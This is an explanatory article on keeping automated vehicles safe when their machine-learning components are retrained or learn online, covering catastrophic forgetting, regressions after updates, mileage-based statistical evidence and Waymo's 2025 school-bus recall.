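# Keeping vehicles safe when their machine-learning components are retrained or learn while driving

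## What does it mean for a vehicle's software to keep learning?

Automated vehicles range from cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision to robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Both depend on machine learning, in which engineers fit part of the software to large collections of examples instead of writing rules for it. This fitting continues after the vehicles are on the road. Companies collect recordings from their fleets, use them to retrain the software, and send the new version to the vehicles. In some research vehicles, and to a small extent in some cars on sale, the software also adjusts itself during the drive. Either way, the vehicle ends up running software that differs from the version that passed the safety tests, and someone has to establish that it is still safe.

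### Parameters and training

The learned part is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness and colour of every pixel in a camera image. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative results to zero. The weights make up most of the parameters. Depending on the job, the output may be the probability that a patch of the image contains a pedestrian, or a path for the car to follow. In symbols, $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $\theta$ is the set of parameters.

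Training means choosing $\theta$. The engineers define a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that grows as the outputs on the training examples move away from the desired ones. An algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

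Here $\nabla L$ is the list of those responses and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many times. Retraining can keep the network's layout and change only the numbers in $\theta$. The network uses the same parameters for many different inputs, so training it on new pictures of cyclists can also change its output for a picture of a bus.

Engineers usually work from written requirements, but no engineer picks the individual values in a neural network. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that a network learns its categories from the training data and has no formal specification. It can therefore learn something other than what its designers intended, and they may find out only when the vehicle behaves unexpectedly.

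### Where the learned components sit

Engineers commonly split driving into four stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a trajectory, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can use machine learning in any of them. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, also lists localisation (working out where the vehicle is) as a task for AI models.

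The robotaxi company Waymo recalls in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that early developers used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green, and that this became unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models, which it described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects and some more abstract numerical summaries. A second handles images and language together and interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. These models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and installs those. The parameters that drive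 the car therefore come from a second round of training. A separate layer on board then checks each trajectory.

Tesla has gone further towards a single network. Fortune (2025) reported that the company replaced hand-written commands with an end-to-end network (one that takes in sensor data and produces driving output), first for city driving and then, in late September 2024, for highways. In *Article 39*, the evidence it has published to support European approval, Tesla describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving and uses eight cameras to observe the surroundings. The product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

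A system's design affects what engineers can check after retraining. If the perception software outputs an explicit list of objects for the planning software to use, engineers can compare that list with what was really there. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering produces no such list, so they have to judge it by its driving. Waymo makes a similar argument against pure end-to-end systems, though as a competitor of Tesla it has a commercial interest in doing so. However, Mohseni and colleagues had already suggested that developers break learned components into smaller ones with narrower tasks, as a practical way to cope with the missing specification.

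### Offline retraining and online learning

Offline retraining means training a new version of a component away from the road and then installing it in the vehicles. Online learning means changing a component's parameters while the vehicle operates.

Waymo's routine is a clear example of offline retraining. Software called the Critic flags poor driving in recordings from the company's robotaxis. Waymo generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, adds them to the training data and retrains the driving software. It then runs the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. Waymo says it deploys the new version only once its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk".

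Tesla also trains new versions centrally and sends them out as updates. *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026), Tessie's third-party copy of Tesla's release notes for 14 April 2026, describes an update that changed both the network and the software that runs it. Tesla upgraded a stage of the network's training and the part of the network that interprets images. It also rewrote the compiler and runtime, which translate the network for the car's computer and run it there, and credited this rewrite with a 20% faster reaction time.

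Online learning exists in cars on sale too, but on a much smaller scale. Hyundai Motor Group, whose brands include Kia and Genesis, developed a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead as the car's owner would. According to Hyundai, the camera and radar record how the owner drives, and a computer in the car derives a pattern from the gap the driver leaves, how hard they accelerate, and how quickly they respond to traffic. The system updates this pattern regularly. Genesis tells owners in *Smart Cruise Control settings*, part of the 2025 GV70 instructions, that the function learns continuously as they drive. Kia's *Based on driving style* adds that it learns only when the driver drives, which presumably keeps it from learning from its own output. Owners can adjust the style by hand. Hyundai says it programmed the system to avoid learning unsafe driving patterns, but does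 not explain how.

In these makers' documents, offline retraining produces the perception and planning networks, while online learning adjusts a few cruise control settings. Hyundai does not describe the car relearning how to detect the vehicle in front. Waymo does not state outright that its cars' parameters stay fixed between releases, but a safety check before each release would be of little use if they changed afterward.

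The wider industry has described the same practice of developing software, testing it, freezing it and only then deploying it. In May 2023 CLEPA and OICA, the trade associations of car-part suppliers and carmakers, submitted their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) to a United Nations working party on vehicle regulation. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, praised the paper for highlighting this practice. He also advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products.

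A vehicle's behaviour can change even when its network's parameters are fixed. A network that follows a cyclist through several camera frames holds temporary values in memory and later discards them, without changing its parameters. Waymo also continuously updates the detailed maps that its cars use as an extra input, and the same network can choose a different path when the map changes. The telecommunication expert warned that map updates could harm the performance of driving systems.

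### What "safe" refers to

A safety property is a statement about behaviour that must always hold, or hold with a stated probability. Some of these fit into a formula. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$, takes a time $\tau$ before its brakes act, and then slows at a constant rate $a$. Its stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}}(v) = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

and the property is that the gap $g$ to a stationary obstacle ahead satisfies $g \ge d_{\text{stop}}(v)$ at every moment. With $\tau = 0.5$ seconds and $a = 6$ metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres and a car at 100 km/h about 78. A computer can check a recorded drive against this inequality, and for a simple enough controller an engineer can prove that the car never breaks it.

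"Recognise every pedestrian" has no such formula. The input is a long list of pixel values, and nobody knows how to write a condition on them that holds exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*: engineers can typically state the desired properties of learned control precisely, but not those of perception. Their example is the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which did not identify her bicycle as an imminent collision until just before impact. Ideally, they write, perception would detect all the elements that matter for control decisions and nothing else. The closest thing to a specification of this ideal is the training data, which may be incomplete or wrong.

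Robustness to small disturbances is one property of perception that can be stated exactly. It requires that $f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x)$ for every input $x'$ within some small distance of $x$. This property is useful but weak, because a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in an image and in every slightly altered copy still satisfies it.

Perception errors can also undermine the stopping-distance property, because the controller can only use the gap to an obstacle that the car has detected. If perception misses a pedestrian at 20 metres and reports a parked van at 60, the controller can satisfy the inequality with $g$ set to 60 metres instead of 20 and still hit the pedestrian.

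In vehicle safety, the operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, except during snowstorms. Marko and colleagues argue that no one can describe such a domain completely, since anything physically possible can happen in it. For example, a cyclist may turn up on a motorway even where the law bans cycling.

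A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Tesla uses the term for the studies behind its European application. These include more than 793,000 miles driven by its engineering fleet in eight European countries, in which Tesla reports no collisions due to the system's performance, and over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, in which it reports no safety-critical events. Tesla concedes that its comparisons across the customer fleet do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, so the results may partly reflect drivers switching the system on where driving was easier. Evidence on this scale takes a long time to gather, and all of it comes from the software in the cars at the time.

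A fail-safe mode is the restricted behaviour, such as slowing, pulling over or stopping, that a vehicle switches to when normal operation is no longer safe. In Tesla's system, for example, the car slows to a complete stop if the driver ignores escalating warnings. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it has to reach a safe state without one.

### The problem as Marko and colleagues posed it

One method of training needs introducing first, because it figures in their proposals. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step $t$ the learner observes a state $s_t$ (say, the positions and speeds of the car and the traffic around it), takes an action $a_t$ (brake, accelerate, steer) and receives a reward $r_t$, a number from a function that the designers wrote. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, often itself a neural network. Training searches for the policy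 with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less: $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Waymo trains its driving software in this way inside a simulator, with rewards and penalties for what it does. That still counts as offline retraining in the sense used here, since the cars on the road do not change in the meantime. (Specialists often call reinforcement learning "online" whenever the learner gathers its own experience, even in simulation.)

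In an October 2020 white paper, Marko and colleagues, from Austrian and German research institutes and technology companies, identified four main technical obstacles to highly automated vehicles: improving vehicles after deployment, coping with uncertainty, verifying vehicles that contain machine learning, and predicting what other road users will do. The last item under verification, sub-challenge 3.5, is how to preserve safety properties in a vehicle whose components keep learning.

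The white paper's example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Pedestrians had begun to wear face masks routinely, and perception software trained on bare faces might need retraining. Developers could do this offline and then update the component, or the component could learn online, during operation. In both cases, according to the white paper, it is very hard to ensure that the adapted component still guarantees safe operation.

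The paper also lists masks, e-scooters, new traffic rules and faster bicycles as changes in the operational design domain during a vehicle's lifetime. Testing a vehicle once and never updating its software is therefore not enough, because conditions on the streets would gradually become different from those in the test.

The white paper describes two directions as promising for sub-challenge 3.5. One is safe reinforcement learning, in which safety objectives help to shape the reward. The other leaves the component free to learn and adds a safety supervisor, which monitors it during operation, detects potential violations of the safety requirements and switches to a fail-safe mode when necessary. The white paper is a research agenda, so it covers each idea in one sentence and gives no experimental evidence for either.

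Neither idea fits the face-mask case very well. A reward scores actions, so a penalty for driving too close to people does not by itself teach a camera network what a masked person looks like. A supervisor can enforce the stopping distance only for pedestrians that a sensor has detected, so it would need another sensor, perhaps lidar or radar, that still works when the network fails. Both ideas look strongest where engineers can write down the safety property and measure everything in it, which is more feasible in control and planning than in perception.

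## Why does evidence about the old model not carry over to the retrained one?

When engineers change conventional software, they can see which lines changed and trace which functions depend on them. They repeat the tests for those functions and keep the rest of the evidence. A repair can still disturb something else, so Marko and colleagues want manufacturers to consider certifying a vehicle again after they fix an error. Engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining in this way. As Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli observe in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), established practice demands few changes to a safety-critical system and clear documentation of each. Machine learning encourages frequent changes and leaves no documentation that could directly support verification. An engineer who compares the old and new parameter files can see that many numbers have changed,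 but can learn almost nothing about which pedestrians the new network misses.

### One set of parameters for every case

Take again the network that engineers train on new pictures of cyclists, and suppose that it already handles a picture $x$ of a bus correctly. One training step changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$, where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the cyclists. If the step is small, the output for the bus changes by about

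$$f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x) - f_\theta(x) \approx \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

The dot is an instruction to multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the products. One list gives the effect of each parameter on the output for the bus, and the other gives its effect on the loss for the cyclists. The sum is zero if the two depend on entirely different parameters, or if the effects happen to cancel. Otherwise the output for the bus moves. It may move in a helpful direction, since a network that gets better at bicycle wheels may also get better at bus wheels. But $L_{\text{new}}$ contains no term for the bus, so nothing in the training prevents a harmful change, and over thousands of steps small changes can add up to a wrong answer. (A mathematical proof about the old network has the same weakness,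 because it holds for the old values of $\theta$.)

In severe cases, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, a network trained on new material does much worse on material it previously handled well. "Catastrophic" refers to the size of the drop in performance, not to crashes.

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how further training changed two planners, networks that take in a list of surrounding objects and output a path for the car. The researchers treated an existing version of each planner as the deployed one and trained it further on about 414,000 samples of recorded driving, split into seven groups presented one after another. They ran each planner through 56 simulated 20-second scenarios before and after this training. To pass a scenario, the car had to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay on the drivable area, go in the right direction and make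 reasonable progress.

The larger network, Diffusion Planner, passed 48 of the 56 scenarios at the start. In one series of updates, the researchers froze all its original parameters and trained only small added modules called adapters, which made up 0.61% of the total. After training on the seventh and last group of data, the planner failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had originally passed and passed only 2 of the 8 it had failed. Nearly all the damage came from training on this last group, labelled "stationary", which raised the average error of the planned path on the other six groups by more than 8 metres. When Li and colleagues moved this group to the beginning or middle of the sequence, training on it did similar damage, but training on the next group largely undid it. The result of an update can therefore depend on the order in which engineers present the data, and freezing 99% of a network's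 parameters does not guarantee that it will keep its old behaviour.

A careful company would probably do better than this. Li and colleagues simulated the stream of updates by dividing up an existing collection of recordings, and they acknowledge that their training recipe may have contributed to the collapse. More importantly, a company can retrain on all its data together. When the researchers mixed the seven groups, the same planner had a driving score of 0.822, compared with 0.318 after training in sequence and 0.823 for the deployed version. Mixing removed most of the forgetting, but the retrained planner drove no better than the deployed one, and better driving was presumably the purpose of the update.

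Forgetting can also make a model worse at recognising objects. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which process images and text together and which developers adapt to driving because of their broad general knowledge. The researchers selected 1,000 unusual scenes from about 200,000 driving scenes and asked each model to name the objects that mattered. A separate language model graded every object on the reference list as clearly perceived (1 point), vaguely perceived (half a point) or not perceived (0). The general-purpose model InternVL3-8B scored 55.2%. RecogDrive-8B, which its developers made by training InternVL3-8B further on driving data, scored 41.3%, about three quarters of the original model's score. In one scene, it missed kerbs and rocks that the original model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path.

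RecogDrive-8B did improve on questions about traffic situations, from 42.4 to 45.5, so a developer who tested only those questions would have recorded a successful update. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the grader belonged to the same family of models as the one that drafted the reference answers, although people checked the answers and other graders ranked the models in much the same order. Prediction networks also forget. In *H2C* (2025), a network's miss rate on the first set of traffic data rose by 28.76% after it learned later sets without protection against forgetting.

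### How a better average hides regressions

Forgetting on this scale would show up in any reasonable test. Smaller losses can disappear inside an improvement.

Suppose engineers test two versions of a pedestrian detector on the same 10,000 pictures, each with one pedestrian. The old version misses 500 and the new one misses 400. The detection rate has gone up from 95% to 96%, which sounds like a safer car. Now suppose that only 150 of the pedestrians are missing from both versions' detections. Then the full picture is:

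| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version detects | 9,250 | 250 | 9,500 |
| Old version misses | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version finds 350 pedestrians that the old one missed, but misses 250 that the old one found. Those 250 are regressions. Engineers cannot work out the number of regressions from the totals alone, because 500 misses by the old version and 400 by the new one are compatible with any number from 0 to 400. They have to run both versions on the same pictures and compare the results for each pedestrian.

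The figure of 150 is invented, but Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in real networks in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They call a regression a negative flip. The networks sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Two of them, with the same design and training data but different random starting values, both reached 78.3% accuracy. On 10.4% of the test pictures, however, one was right and the other wrong. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one network with the other turns 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong without improving accuracy. In another test, a larger network cut the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. It got about 9.3% of the pictures newly right and 4.89% newly wrong.

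Yan and colleagues also compared the number of regressions with the number expected if the two versions made their mistakes independently. In the pedestrian example, independent mistakes would overlap on only 20 pictures and produce 380 regressions. In the photograph tests, two networks of the same design had about 30% of the regressions expected under independence, which would be roughly 115 in the pedestrian example. The example's figure of 250 regressions is therefore on the pessimistic side, though the ratio from photographs may not hold for pedestrians at night.

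Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their planners. Across 12 series of updates to the smaller planner, PlanTF, they compared each scenario's result just after the planner had learned that scenario's group with its result at the end of the series. Out of 576 comparisons, 116 went from pass to fail and 117 from fail to pass, while the average hardly changed. Some of these changes are noise, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on between 4 and 13 of the 56 scenarios. Changes caused by noise still matter for a safety case, because the car will run one particular version of the planner.

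The choice of average can also mislead. After the updates, PlanTF's planned paths were closer to the recorded human driving in half of those 12 series, but it drove worse in all 12 in simulation, where its own decisions determined what happened next. A company that released updates based on the first measure would have approved six planners that drove worse in simulation.

The new network may also lose its robustness to small disturbances in a picture, even if it still gives the right answer for the undisturbed version. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this as a separate kind of regression, and a test on undisturbed pictures will not find it.

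### Training methods that reduce regressions

The most direct remedy is replay, in which engineers keep some old examples and mix them into the new training. Li and colleagues stored 512 samples from each group that a planner had finished training on and added them to later rounds. They also tried gradient projection, which follows from the formula for the bus. Before each step, the algorithm removes the part of the update that would change the network's response to earlier inputs. Ideally, the sum of products is zero for the changes that remain.

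The table gives their results for one order of the seven groups. "Lost" counts scenarios that the deployed version passed and the final version failed, and "gained" counts the reverse.

| Version | PlanTF: score | PlanTF: lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: score | Diffusion Planner: lost / gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| All parameters retrained | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
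| Adapters only | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

On a larger set of 630 scenarios, Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, against 0.851 for the deployed version, so neither method is as close to a complete fix as the results above suggest. With a different random seed, the projection run ended measurably below the deployed planner. PlanTF lost more than it gained with every method. Replay also protects only what the engineers have stored. Here they had kept nothing from the deployed planners' original training, so neither method could act in the first round. When the "stationary" group came first, protection therefore started too late to prevent the damage in Diffusion Planner.

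Another approach penalises changes to important parameters. In elastic weight consolidation, the engineers train on

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on parameter $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The cost is a network that is harder to teach. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares several ways of refining a driving network after its first training. This penalty kept general forgetting low, but left the largest share of hard cases unsolved, 39.6%. For a company that retrains in order to fix hard cases, that is a serious drawback.

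Yan and colleagues aimed at the regressions themselves. Their starting point was distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. Plain distillation also teaches the new network the old one's mistakes. Their version, focal distillation, puts extra weight on the examples that the old network got right:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta\, c_i\big]\, D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)$$

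Here $c_i$ is 1 if the old network was right about example $i$ and 0 if it was wrong, and $D$ measures the distance between the two outputs. In the main test on photographs, ordinary retraining produced 6.44% negative flips. Plain distillation ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) reduced this to 3.90%, and focal distillation with $\beta=5$ to 2.35%. Copying the old network only where it was right ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$) did worse, at 5.25%, apparently because the new network has to be trained to match the old one on all examples to reproduce any of its behaviour reliably. With $\beta=20$ the benefit vanished.

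Yan and colleagues got the lowest figure, 1.70%, by averaging the outputs of 16 networks in both the old and the new version, which reduces the effect of random differences between training runs. That needs 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, and they consider it impractical at scale. The same objection applies to cars, which have to run their networks many times a second on a fixed computer. They also tested the case closest to a car company's routine, starting the new network from the old one's parameters, and still found negative flips.

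None of these methods reached zero regressions, which is to be expected. A developer can get zero regressions by keeping the old network, but then nothing improves. Changing the network through training requires a quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, and a count of regressions jumps in whole numbers. Xie and colleagues stated the requirement exactly, as a limit, which could be set to zero, on the rate of negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains that they then relaxed this limit into an extra distillation term, which training can trade against accuracy. Even a network with no regressions on any stored example can have them on other pictures.

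Developers can still reject any update that shows a regression in testing. But even if the old network got 10,000 fresh pictures right and the new one gets them all right too, the true rate of regressions could be about 3 in 10,000. That figure comes from the same statistics that apply to miles on the road.

### How many miles one version needs

Let $p$ be the chance of a failure, say a fatal crash, in one mile of driving. If it is the same in every mile and the miles are independent, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians ask which values of $p$ would make such a clean record improbable, and usually draw the line at 5%:

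$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ miles with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ per mile. A car with a failure rate above this bound would have had at most a 5% chance of driving those $n$ miles without a failure. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the car is safe.

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, its developer must drive it $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. Strigini (2021) restates this as 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years. Showing that the car's rate is 20% lower than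 the human rate, if some deaths occur along the way, takes about 5 billion miles.

The calculation assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout. An update may change it, so strictly speaking the count of miles must restart from zero. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) cites IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. A company that released a new version every month would have to drive 275 million miles each month, which would take about 15,000 vehicles running day and night at Strigini's 25 miles per hour. With online learning, the count could restart during a single trip.

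Adding up the miles of all versions does not show that the current one is safe. Waymo, for example, has reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, which is not far from Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it retrained its software repeatedly over that distance. If version $k$ drove $n_k$ miles with failure rate $p_k$, the chance of no failures is about $e^{-\sum n_k p_k}$, so a clean record limits only the average rate, weighted by miles. Suppose a fleet drove 275 million miles without a death, and its current version drove the last 5 million of them. The upper bound on that version's death rate is $3/(5\times10^6)$ per mile, or 60 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 55 times the human rate. The miles alone do not rule out a rate that high, though nobody would seriously expect it.

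Less severe events are easier to count. For something that happens once in a million miles, 3 million miles without one are enough, and a large fleet can drive those after every update. So a developer can soon learn whether a new version has more minor collisions, but cannot learn directly whether it kills more people.

### Carrying part of the evidence forward

Salako and colleagues consider it too strict to discard all evidence about the old version after a change. A small change can radically reduce a system's reliability, but this is rare. Good experience with the old version is surely some evidence that the new one is reliable, though it is hard to say how much.

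Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* with Bayesian statistics, which treats the failure rate as unknown and assigns probabilities to its possible values. The assessor starts with a prior, the probabilities before any driving, and updates it as the car covers more miles. Because there are so few failures to learn from, the result depends heavily on the prior, and a convenient but unjustified choice could make a dangerous car look safe. The researchers therefore ask the assessor for only a few beliefs that evidence can support. Of all the priors that fit these beliefs, they use the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

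For a single version, the main belief is a probability $\theta$ that the car has met an ambitious engineering goal, a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The least favourable prior then places the car exactly at the goal with probability $\theta$, and just above the required limit $p$ with probability $1-\theta$. After $n$ miles without a failure, confidence that the car meets the limit is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

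In their example, the goal is 100 times safer than a human driver, the limit is the human rate, and $\theta$ is 0.9. Confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With $\theta = 0.1$, it takes 476 million miles. An assessor who is already fairly sure of the car therefore needs less driving than a doubtful one.

For an update, they also assume that, with probability $\varphi$, the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If $\varphi$ is exactly 1, all those miles count as evidence for the new version, which needs no further testing. If $\varphi$ is 0.99, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, also without a death. If $\varphi$ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

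That last figure looks absurd, but it follows from the assessor's reasons for trusting each version. The assessor had a direct reason to believe that the old version met the engineering goal. The only reason to believe the same of the new version is its relation to the old one, and there is a 20% chance that this relation does not hold. In the worst case, that entire 20% is assigned to the possibility that the old car was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly over the limit. More clean miles from the old car make this possibility more likely, so beyond a certain point, a better record for the old version lowers confidence in the new one.

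*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this paradox with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. It assumes that the new version has probability $\varphi$ of being no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. More good experience with the old version then always helps, but only up to a ceiling. If the new version has not yet driven, the paper's formula for the guaranteed confidence in it approaches $\varphi$ as the old version's failure-free record grows. With $\varphi = 0.9$, no amount of driving by the old version can guarantee 95% confidence in the new one before it has driven.

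The argument therefore depends on $\varphi$, and on whether retraining justifies a high value. The researchers' clearest example of unconditional improvement is adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too, so its failure rate cannot be higher unless the monitor itself does harm. A retrained model, however, can fail where the old one did not, as the 250 pedestrians in the table and the negative flips that Yan and colleagues counted show. A developer may still have good grounds to expect fewer failures overall, but those grounds have to come from a different argument.

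Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar fixes have made a system less reliable. By the $3/n$ rule, a developer that relied on this record alone would need about 300 comparable updates, none of them harmful, to support $\varphi = 0.99$ with 95% confidence. To know that none had raised the rate of fatal crashes, the developer would have had to measure that rate for each update, which is what it was trying to avoid. Simulation results and minor collisions can substitute for these measurements if they rise and fall with fatal crashes. Such substitutes can mislead, as they did with the planners that came closer to human driving but drove worse.

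The Bayesian method also assumes that miles are independent and that the failure rate is constant between updates. Comparing versions also requires the roads and traffic to stay comparable. The large value of $\theta$ would have to come from something like a simple, separately verified safety system behind the learned one, but Terrosi and colleagues found in simulation that further training of the learned part can make such a system less effective. One of the researchers behind the method conceded in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, that even with these refinements "strong claims remain hard to prove".

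In practice a company cannot wait for tens of millions of miles before it releases each version. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a gradual rollout that keeps the risk of accidents acceptable at each stage and uses safe operation so far to justify the next expansion. With an update, a few vehicles would run the new version first. A regression that turns up once in a million miles might then appear while only those vehicles are exposed, but one that kills somebody once in 50 million miles would probably reach the whole fleet.

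## What has happened when robotaxi fleets were updated to fix a safety fault?

Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 show in unusual detail what can happen after a robotaxi fleet receives new software. A manufacturer in the United States that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. A software recall does not require cars to go back to a workshop, and Waymo, which owns its robotaxis, installs the corrected version itself. NHTSA publishes the reports, but Waymo writes them, so the causes they give are the company's own diagnoses.

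### How an operator releases an update

Engineers can begin with log replay, in which they feed recordings of earlier drives to the new version and compare its decisions with the old version's. The sensor data are real, but the recorded traffic cannot react to what the new version does. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the driver behind it in the recording carries on as before. In a simulator, other road users can respond, so engineers can see the effects of the new version's decisions. How far they can trust the results depends on how realistic those responses are.

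Before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025, it tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. It did this to collect enough examples of events such as crashes and system failures, and it also generated synthetic scenarios. Employees, journalists and other guests rode on freeways for more than a year before the launch.

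An operator can also run the new version in shadow mode, where the software processes live sensor data from a car on the road and decides what it would do, while the old version or a human driver stays in control. Engineers then study the moments when the decisions differed. This tests the new version on today's streets without putting anyone at risk. Like log replay, though, it is limited because the car never goes where the new version would have taken it.

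The next step is a staged rollout like the one Bishop and colleagues proposed, which starts with a few cars. Waymo's recall reports describe parts of this routine. The company releases software on a regular schedule and can send out an urgent correction, called a hotfix, between releases. It updates the fleet in steps. A Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive, and a Safety Board decides on recalls.

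If a new release has a fault, the operator can roll it back by reinstalling the previous version. A rollback is quick, but it also removes every improvement in the new release, and it helps only if the previous version did not have the same fault.

One well-known rollback involved a driver-assistance system, not a robotaxi. In October 2021 Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta to owners testing the software, then withdrew it within about a day because of a fault that caused false collision warnings and could make a car brake for no reason. Tesla restored the previous version, issued a corrected one and filed a recall for 11,704 cars. It traced the fault to communication between two chips in the car's computer. The fault came from the update but not from retraining, and tests of the network alone would probably have missed it.

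### The school-bus recall

Waymo's fault took weeks to appear, while Tesla's was obvious to drivers within hours. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, but on 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path.

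By Waymo's account, this was a regression in which the changed predictions led an older software feature to do something dangerous. Waymo does not disclose whether it changed the method by retraining a network or rewriting code. The case shows that an update can undo safe behaviour, but not that retraining did so here.

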